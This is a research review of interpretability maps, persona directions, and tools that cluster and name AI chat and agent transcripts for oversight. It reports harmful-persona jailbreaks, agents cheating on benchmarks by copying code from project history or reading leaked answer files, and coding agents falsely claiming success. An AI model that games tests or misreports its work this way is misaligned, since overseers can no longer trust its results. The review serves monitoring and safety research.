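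*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task generally fail on another, and that most pairs of truth directions have a cosine below 0.5. The paper calls such pairs nearly orthogonal, but that description is too loose. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Some of these tasks may share part of a truth direction, but too little for a probe to transfer.

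### The assistant axis

A language model can answer as a pirate or a ghost, but its developers train it to answer as a helpful assistant by default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped such characters in the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles under five different prompts, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged how fully each answer stayed in character. The researchers averaged each model's middle-layer states separately over the answers that were fully in character and those that were partly in character, so each role gave one point, or two if it had answers of both kinds.

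Lu and colleagues used PCA to find the main directions among these 377 to 463 points and named each direction by looking at the roles at its ends. The first component had bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and reviewers, analysts and consultants at the other. It ordered the roles similarly in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant lay almost at the end of the first component, at 3% of the range, but well inside the range on the next nine. This position supported the name "assistant-like" before anyone had intervened in the model.

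The names of the other components are much less certain. The third component runs from solitary to relational roles in Gemma, from empathetic to blunt ones in Qwen, and from passionate to robotic ones in Llama, and the researchers put a question mark after all three names. They acknowledge that these interpretations come mainly from inspection and would need support from steering experiments.

For their experiments, Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the average default state minus the average state across all fully played roles. At the middle layer, the cosine between this axis and the first component was above 0.71, so the two directions could be up to 45 degrees apart. Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference of averages for other models, because the first component in those models might represent something else.

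The researchers tested whether the name fit the axis by steering, which means adding a multiple of the axis to the model's states while it writes. When they steered away from the assistant, the models more readily took on other identities. For example, Qwen, told to act as an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. They also tested jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers, that assigned the model a harmful persona. These succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without steering, and steering towards the assistant made the models more resistant to them.

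A gentler intervention, activation capping, changes a state only when it strays too far:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min\left(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0\right),$$

where $h$ is the state, $v$ is the axis and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. With $v$ of length one and $\tau=5$, a state at position 7 stays as it is and a state at position 2 moves up to 5. Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks. The researchers chose the layers and the limit by comparing many settings on these same tests, so the figure is probably somewhat optimistic.

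These experiments support the axis as a direction that influences behaviour, but they give less support to labelling a whole region of the map. Lu and colleagues assigned Qwen a role in the first turn of a conversation and made a harmful request in the second. The first turn's position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for only 15% to 27% of the variation. The roles "angel" and "demon" lay at similar distances from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. States near the assistant end very rarely led to harm, so labelling them "probably safe" would have been more reliable than labelling every distant state "harmful".

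Lu and colleagues also followed the models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when the subject was coding or writing, and moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The researchers call this movement persona drift. It cannot be one of the false arcs that PCA produces from smooth paths, because they had fixed the axis beforehand. Much of the drift may be a response to what the user has just written, rather than the gradual slide the term implies, since the user's latest message alone predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position.

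Three later papers test the axis in other ways. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) tried it in nine languages. Steering towards the assistant cut the rate of harmful assistance from 51% to 23%. Steering away from it raised the rate, and an axis computed in the conversation's own language raised it by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did. The English axis therefore works well in other languages too.

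*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested whether the axis also explains why models defer to authoritative sources. Removing the assistant direction changed the results by at most 1.1 percentage points. This negative result makes the axis's name more credible, because a direction that altered every kind of compliance would need a broader name.

A direction can also shift a model's states along the assistant axis just because the two point partly the same way. To allow for this, *Many Are My Names* (2026) used random features to estimate how much movement the angle alone would produce. Only movement beyond that amount is evidence that a feature is specially connected to the assistant.

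### Reasoning paths drawn with t-SNE

In *Landscape of Thoughts*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) map how a model moves towards an answer as it reasons through a multiple-choice question. The map is meant to give a quicker overview than reading the reasoning, which they estimate takes a person about 30 seconds for one chain, or 50 minutes for 100.

Their states come from the probabilities of the possible answers, not from the network's layers. After each step $s$ of the reasoning, they calculate how likely the model is to give each answer $c$ next, and convert this to a distance,

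$$d(s,c)=p(c\mid s)^{-1/|c|},$$

where $|c|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. For four one-token answers with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the distances are 1.4, 10, 10 and 10. The program divides these by their sum, which gives 0.05, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.32. It then reorders the list so that the correct answer always comes first, which allows paths from different questions to share a map. t-SNE turns the lists into points. Finally, the program draws the paths that ended in a correct answer in blue and the others in red, with a separate picture for each fifth of the path.

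The colours are bound to separate at the end, because the researchers sort the paths by whether the final answer was correct, and a state's position depends on which answer is nearest. Successful paths must therefore finish near the correct answer and failed ones near a wrong answer, even if the reasoning in between had no effect, so only the earlier pictures can show something new.

In those pictures, failed paths seemed to gather around a wrong answer early, sometimes after 20% to 40% of the steps, while successful paths reached the right answer only near the end. The researchers checked this in the original lists by measuring how fast each path approached its own final state, and found that failed paths approached theirs faster ($p=0.008$). Pictures made with UMAP and PaCMAP showed similar patterns.

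Zhou and colleagues also measured how often the leading answer at an intermediate step matched the final one. It matched less often in failed paths than in successful ones, even though failed paths approached their final state quickly. A labeller who named the early red clusters "committed to a wrong answer" would therefore have misdescribed some of the paths in them.

The researchers report a very strong correlation between a model's accuracy and how direct its paths are. They calculate directness from positions on the two-dimensional map, so this result is an exception to their statement that their main findings do not depend on the map. Because t-SNE stretches moderate distances into wide gaps, the result needs repeating with the original lists.

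Zhou and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the original lists to predict which paths are correct, and used it to weight the votes of several paths. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy rose from about 30% with an unweighted vote to above 65%. Guessing would score 50%, so the gain is less impressive than it looks. Still, the classifier did better than guessing, so the lists hold useful information about whether a path will succeed. The classifier also improved results in some, but not all, cases on datasets and models it had not seen.

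### Simplified models that fail on new data

A projection that keeps everything important about familiar states may still omit information the model needs in unfamiliar ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) by running the model on the projected states instead of the full ones.

They trained small language models on sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. It does this with attention, which computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token and another called a key for each earlier token. Attention then gives most weight to the tokens whose keys best match the query.

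The researchers projected the keys and queries with singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. In the resulting picture, the direction of a point clearly showed how deeply its bracket was nested, much as in an algorithm other researchers had written by hand for this task. A viewer could reasonably have concluded that the model attends to the most recent bracket at the same depth.

Friedman and colleagues then replaced every key and query with its projection onto the leading directions, left the rest of the model unchanged, and compared the modified model's predictions with the original's. In another version, they ran k-means and replaced each key and query with the nearest cluster centre. They computed the directions and the clusters from 1,000 training sequences.

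With only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. On sequences nested more than ten deep, the original got about 75% of the predictions right. A version with eight dimensions did badly at depths 11 and 12, but the original did not. The clustered version also matched the original less well on new data. The simplified models kept coarse information, such as whether a depth was odd or even, and lost the finer differences between depths.

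Someone who uses a simplified model to predict the original's behaviour can also overestimate how well the original performs. When the researchers put all the attention on the single best-matching key, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on deeply nested sequences.

The team repeated the test with larger models trained to predict the next character in Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals better on new Java functions than on code in JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was widest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Reducing one attention head, a unit of the attention mechanism, to 16 dimensions cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. But the team found no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues to the correct bracket.

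The data used to compute a projection can cause it to omit important directions. If no sequence in the sample goes deeper than ten, the directions that distinguish depths 11 and 12 may vary so little that the projection drops them. Adding deeper sequences might help, but an important feature can also be weak in the representation itself. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that networks represent some features with more variance than others for reasons such as how simple the features are and how early the network learned them. The paper warns that autoencoders share the problem because they learn to reconstruct the features with the most variance first.

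These were small models, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time. But a similar failure occurred in a model of ordinary size, where the early-layer truth direction reversed on negated statements. A label for an agent's state can therefore be right in every common situation someone checks and wrong in a rare one, so the checks should include situations that weren't used to draw the map.

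### Labels chosen before the plot

Truth dominated Marks and Tegmark's maps partly because they had designed the statements to differ in little else. Ordinary text also varies in topic, style and length, and any of these may dominate the first two components instead.

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, mapped the internal states of Gemma 3 4B for 85 statements that were coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or undecided. At layer 12, the first component held 92.2% of the variance, but this did not make the map a good one, because the component measured almost only the length of each state's vector (correlation 0.99995). When Lee rescaled all the vectors to the same length, the component's share fell to 26.1%. The four kinds of statement did not form four separate clusters at any layer Lee mapped. A probe at layer 18 could still tell coherent statements from the rest with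 a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where chance is 0.50, so the states contained information that the map did not show.

The opposite mistake is to take a clean separation for the main structure. Suppose each state has 4,096 uncorrelated numbers with a variance of 1, and three unrelated properties (truth, topic and language) each split the states in half. The two halves lie 6 units apart for truth, 5.9 for topic and 5.8 for language, each along a different direction. With enough data, PCA puts truth on the first axis and topic on the second. If the researcher colours the points by truth, the colours separate almost perfectly, although that axis holds only about 0.24% of the variance. Language divides the states nearly as sharply but doesn't appear on the two-axis map.

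*Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) studied a model that listens and speaks at the same time. The researchers labelled moments as mainly listening or mainly speaking, and the two groups separated on PCA maps of most layers. They took this as support for their steering direction. In the deeper layers, however, the groups separated most clearly along the second component, so something other than the difference between listening and speaking accounted for more of the variance there.

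Averaging before plotting can also make one property dominate. Lu and colleagues averaged the states for each role over hundreds of answers to the same questions, which removed most of the effect of each answer's content. In ordinary chat responses, all their persona components together explained only 19% to 34% of the variance. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) averaged states over many texts to make some of its plots clearer. Such a map can show that groups differ on average, but a labeller judging a single state also needs to know how widely individual states spread.

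The danger of a misleading separation is greater when the labels are used to choose the axis, as they are in a difference of averages. For example, if half of 100 states, each made of 4,096 random numbers, are coloured red at random and the rest blue, the colours will separate by about 13 standard deviations along the axis joining their averages. This happens because each state helped to determine the average of its own colour. New states coloured at random will not separate along that axis. Such a plot is evidence only if the points it shows were not used to choose the axis.

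Structure that accounts for little of the variance in the data can still be real. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses UMAP to map tokens by how parts of a model respond to them. On the map, the researchers noticed a group of spacing tokens, which they called the spacing fin. The group disappeared into a dense cluster when they plotted the first three principal components, and they concluded that the information separating it lay in the fourth component or beyond. The UMAP map showed the group but not how little of the variance separated it from other tokens.

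A labeller can look for competing explanations by recolouring the same map by text length, topic, source or last word. If one of these separates the points as cleanly as the chosen label does, the labeller needs to test examples where the two explanations differ. To distinguish truth from probability, for instance, they could use statements that are true but improbable, or false but probable. It also helps to ask someone to outline the groups on an uncoloured map before they see any labels.

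## Clusters of agent transcripts named by a language model

A person can read much of the state of an agent built on a language model, including the user's instructions, the agent's messages, the commands it runs and the output they return. But the transcript of a single run can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*. At 250 words a minute, a person would need ten hours to read 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words.

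Newer tools therefore use a language model to summarise each transcript, sort the summaries into clusters, and use a model to name each cluster. A person reads the name first and uses it to decide whether to look at any of the cluster's members, whereas on a map such as CLRVis the labeller looks at some members of a region before deciding on a label.

### From conversations to names in Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built it to learn how people use Claude without having staff read private conversations. Clio sorts people's conversations with Claude rather than agents' runs, but many later tools follow similar steps.

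Clio starts with a question, such as what the user is asking for overall. A small model answers it for each conversation in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other identifying details. A second network turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. K-means then groups the embeddings. Tamkin and colleagues found that k-means worked surprisingly well, even though conversations form a continuous range rather than separate clusters.

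To name a cluster, a stronger model reads 50 randomly chosen summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries from other clusters that are closest to the cluster's centre. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours. The model is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the cluster's summaries, not just one or two.

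A large run produces thousands of clusters, so Clio also arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the clusters' names and descriptions, and Claude proposes broader categories, merges duplicates and assigns each cluster to a category. Clio repeats these steps until only a few top-level categories remain. Analysts can browse the hierarchy as a tree, or look at a UMAP map coloured by language or by how often Claude refused. Clio does not use the map to form or name the clusters, so the map's distortions cannot change them.

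Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, assuming 1,000 clusters of 100 conversations each. At three seconds per cluster name, a person could read all 1,000 names in 50 minutes.

Grouping can also reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. Clio identified a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each conversation was acceptable by itself, but investigators found that the accounts were being used together to abuse the service.

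### How accurate Clio's groups and names were

Staff checked samples from each stage by hand, using random conversations and ones that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. The researchers also tested the whole process on synthetic conversations with known topics.

| Check | Ordinary material | Flagged or harmful material |
|---|---|---|
| Summary is accurate | 93% | 98% |
| Cluster name is accurate | 99% | 96% |
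| Name of higher-level category is accurate | 95% | 99% |
| Synthetic chat ends up under the right topic | 94% | 84% |

For the synthetic test, Claude wrote 19,476 chats on 20 ordinary topics in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the chats without being given the topics, then matched each cluster to one of them. Accuracy varied little by language, from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English, compared with 5% for random guessing.

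The lower score of 84% comes from 19,488 chats on 18 harmful topics. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's reluctance to deal with such material, which also made the test chats worse, and partly to overlap between topics such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

Neither synthetic test shows how Clio handles rare events, because the topics averaged about 1,000 chats each. Clio also received the list of correct topics for the last step. When it generated its own categories, it put many chats about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Someone looking for geopolitics would probably skip that category, even though its name isn't wrong.

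On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there, so a cluster's name can also pass the check for accuracy while being wrong for several members. When reviewers rejected the name of a cluster of flagged conversations, the most common reason was that the name described the type of harm too generally.

### Docent and the search for known faults

*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presented the research organisation Transluce's tool for agents' transcripts. The user asks a question, such as why the agent got stuck, and a language model writes a short description of how each transcript matches the question. A large model then proposes categories for these descriptions, and a smaller model sorts the descriptions into them.

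The researchers tried Docent on InterCode, a set of hacking exercises in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-4o solved an average of 68.6% of the 79 tasks over five runs. Docent clustered the reasons the agent got stuck, many of which involved missing software. A second clustering showed which programs the agent had tried to use. After the researchers installed these and turned on network access, the success rate rose to 78%, which is good evidence that the clusters had identified a real fault. But GPT-4o still never solved 11 tasks, and the researchers had to find out by hand that four of them were broken.

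In another set of hacking exercises, a search for unintended shortcuts found a run in which the agent had read the answer in a file left there by accident. After the researchers removed the answer, the agent failed in ten further attempts.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that Docent's summaries often contain false positives. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that people agreed with Docent's flags on 87% of 49 flagged runs from one benchmark, 94% of 36 from a second, and all 31 from a third. The researchers did not measure how many faults Docent missed, because finding a missed fault in such long transcripts is much harder than checking a flag.

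### Hodoscope and faults nobody has described

Docent works best when the user already has something to look for. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, present a tool for finding out what to look for. Each point on its map is a single action, such as a command. A language model describes the action and its likely purpose in about 20 words, and t-SNE maps the embeddings of these descriptions. The tool then compares groups of runs, such as those of different models. At point $p$ on the map, it calculates

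$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}\hat f_{g'}(p) ,$$

where $\hat f_g$ is the density of group $g$'s actions and $K$ is the number of groups. If one model's density is 0.08 and those of three others are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the difference is 0.06. The map shows such areas in red. Clusters get no names, so the reviewer has to open points to find out what the agent did.

The researchers found a new fault this way in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project. A red cluster for the model MiniMax-M2.5 contained actions that copied the original code from the project's saved history. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models' scores fell by about 12 points each.

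Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to view before finding the first confirmed case of cheating. They used Commit0 and two benchmarks with known problems: ImpossibleBench, whose tasks an agent can pass only by cheating, and a faulty set-up of SWE-bench that exposed the solutions. They compared Hodoscope's suggested order with a random order and with one based on HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves out scattered points.

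| Order of viewing | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

These are averages over ten runs, and they count only actions from the group known to contain the cheating. A reviewer who didn't know which model was at fault would have to check the top of every model's list. The method also needs a suitable comparison, because a fault equally common in every group does not stand out.

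### Facts that the summary leaves out

The summary limits which clusters can form. Suppose a customer-service agent issues a refund correctly but reads another customer's medical record along the way. If the summary describes only the agent's task, the run is grouped with the other refunds. Unless the summaries mention that the agent read the record, such incidents can't form their own cluster or appear in a cluster's name.

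Clio's reviewers found that the summaries' main error was leaving out some of the user's requests in long conversations on several topics, although they tended to include the more harmful ones. An agent's run can have far more steps than a conversation, so one short summary probably omits more.

Hodoscope reduces this problem by summarising each action separately, but it has the model leave out file names and the contents of successful output. Opening a confidential file could therefore produce the same summary as opening an ordinary one. Removing these details also helps, though. Without summaries, the first case on SWE-bench appeared at position 31 instead of 3, probably because actions were grouped by project rather than by purpose.

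Repeated summarising can also produce attractive names for poor groups. Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, tested LLooM on summaries of bills from the US Congress. LLooM summarises texts, clusters the summaries and summarises again. They measured purity, the share of documents that belong to the most common true topic in their group. LLooM scored 0.23, and an older method that groups documents by shared words scored 0.70. The older method produced 65 groups to LLooM's 44, which makes high purity somewhat easier. Li and colleagues attribute LLooM's low score to information lost at each step, but they still found its topics reasonable and appealing.

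### Rare events and the number of groups

k-means puts every item in some cluster, so a single strange run joins whichever large group is nearest. Clio also discards small clusters to protect privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of the limit. Anthropic turns this rule off for safety investigations. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and that it cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

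Serious faults can be too rare to form a cluster. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that coding agents made severely misleading claims of success in 1.8% of 4,788 transcripts from a public collection (about 86) and 0.1% of 3,627 of Transluce's own (about four). The 86 could form a cluster if their summaries mentioned the misleading claims, but the four would fall below a minimum cluster size of 50.

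Other algorithms leave scattered points out of every cluster, so the cluster names don't cover them. *OmicsBench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse biological data, used HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 60 to group descriptions of failures. The 15 clusters held only 54% of the failed attempts. The other 46% would include any kind of failure with fewer than 60 cases, unless a larger cluster had absorbed it.

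The number of groups depends heavily on the method and its settings. Li and colleagues ran TopicGPT on the bills with three language models and got 73, 118 and 317 topics. They also had a model write 2,000 science-fiction summaries based on 16 themes. TopicGPT produced four topics from these summaries, too few to distinguish the themes. LLooM produced 269, which leaves only about seven summaries per topic.

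Known faults can help in choosing the clustering settings, but the best settings for one set of transcripts may not suit another. When Zhong and colleagues used known cases of cheating to tune HDBSCAN, the best minimum cluster size was 128 on Commit0, 256 on ImpossibleBench and 2 on SWE-bench.

### When the name fits most members

Suppose that five of the 100 runs in a cluster are dangerous and the rest are ordinary refunds. If the naming model reads 50 random summaries, as in Clio, there is a 97% chance that at least one comes from a dangerous run. But the model is instructed to write a name that reflects most of the cluster, so it will probably still write something like "Process customer refunds". A reader who sees this name, which is correct for 95 of the runs, would have no reason to open the five dangerous ones.

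In a much larger cluster, the model's sample could miss all five, as a labeller's random sample can. The model that named the clusters in *OmicsBench* read only the eight most central descriptions in each cluster and three from its boundary, so it could easily miss an unusual minority.

The model may also miss a problem in its input. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent looked up the solution in a project's history, and the model labelled it a routine investigation step. It identified the problem only after the researchers gave it a report of the issue. A model that makes this mistake would probably give a cluster of such actions a name that makes them sound harmless.

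Some newer systems have stricter rules for names. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) requires names to refer to observable behaviour, such as moving without confirming the layout, because a model might otherwise call every coordination failure "verification". *ProbeLLM* (2026) warns that a dense cluster can mix several kinds of error. It therefore gives its naming model typical and borderline failures, each paired with a similar case in which the tested model succeeded.

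*ProbeAgent* (2026) accepts a description only if it fits every failure in the group and none of the nearest failures outside it. Otherwise the group stays unresolved. This rule would reject a description that fits only 95 of a group's 100 members. However, the same model writes and checks the description, and it checks it against explanations of the failures, which could be wrong. The rule also covers only runs that the system has already diagnosed as failures, so it can miss a dangerous run that completes its task.

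### Whether people notice wrong names

People can often match a good name to typical members of its cluster. In *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025), people saw representative papers from a cluster and tried to pick its name from a list that included random alternatives. For plant biology, they chose correctly 78% of the time. But they could easily have chosen correctly even if the name was incomplete, because the papers were typical of the cluster and the alternatives were unrelated.

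*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) studied how experts respond to a model's list of topics. Four policy experts analysed interviews about AI policy in India. Two received 22 topics written by a GPT-4 model, mostly merged or deleted topics instead of adding new ones, and ended with 12. The two who worked without the list ended with 27. All four agreed on a final list of 20, including five that the model had missed entirely. The paper describes these five as uncommon, although one of them, civil society advocacy, had 16.4% coverage in the first set of interviews.

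The experts then assigned the agreed topics to paragraphs of other interviews. They made 44% of the assignments the model had made when they worked alone, and 71% when they could see its suggestions. They also worked 2.3 times as fast with the suggestions. Choi and colleagues call the increase in agreement anchoring, though some of the suggestions may have corrected real oversights. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a similar shift towards the model's labels among crowd workers.

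Descriptions of known problems can also narrow what a model looks for. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating found with Hodoscope to the instructions of models that check transcripts. Two weaker models became better at separating cheating from honest runs. But at a false alarm rate of 5% on honest runs, the share of cheating that GPT-5.4-mini caught fell from 86% to 58%.

A description can match nearly everything in a group and still be misleading. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 participants groups of images on which an object detector had often failed. The participants described the kind of image that seemed to cause the failures, and the researchers tested the descriptions on other images. Only 51% of the 136 testable descriptions were correct. For groups formed by clustering, 60% of the descriptions that matched at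 least 15 of the 20 images shown were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of those groups. Three people described each group, and in 75% of cases at least one disagreed with the others.

These participants wrote the descriptions after looking at the images, so the study shows how hard it is to describe a group, not how well people check a name someone else wrote. None of these studies planted wrong names and counted how many people noticed. Researchers could adapt the procedure in *ProxAnn* (Hoyle and Boyd-Graber, 2025), where people read some members of a cluster, work out a category and apply it to other documents. If people did this before seeing the model's name for the cluster, disagreements would show which names need checking.

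### Reading the name or opening the members

A cluster's name takes about three seconds to read. Reading all 100 summaries in a cluster, at eight seconds each, would take 13 minutes, and doing this for 1,000 clusters would take 222 hours. The original transcripts can reveal what the summaries omit, but reading a whole transcript takes ten hours, so reviewers need to go straight to the relevant passage.

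Hodoscope makes this practical by splitting transcripts into actions. Its makers needed less than ten minutes for each of the three benchmarks and opened at most 12 actions. Some newer versions of Docent link claims to their evidence. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, the agent's reports cite every run behind each claim. In Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026), a similar process took about 15 minutes to find cheating on a software benchmark. A reader can follow these links to the evidence to check whether a reported behaviour occurred, but needs to open other cluster members at random to find behaviour the report omits. Most of Clio's users can't do either, because only a few authorised staff may see the conversations.

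Scores for individual conversations could help people decide which ones to open. Claude rates how concerning each conversation is from 1 to 5, and in a check of 200 conversations its ratings correlated with people's at 0.84. Tamkin and colleagues plotted each cluster's average rating and left out clusters below 1.75 to keep the chart readable. A cluster with 95 conversations rated 1 and five rated 5 averages only 1.2, so it would not appear. If the tool also showed the highest rating next to each cluster's name, a reader who saw a 5 beside "Process customer refunds" would know to open a conversation with that rating.
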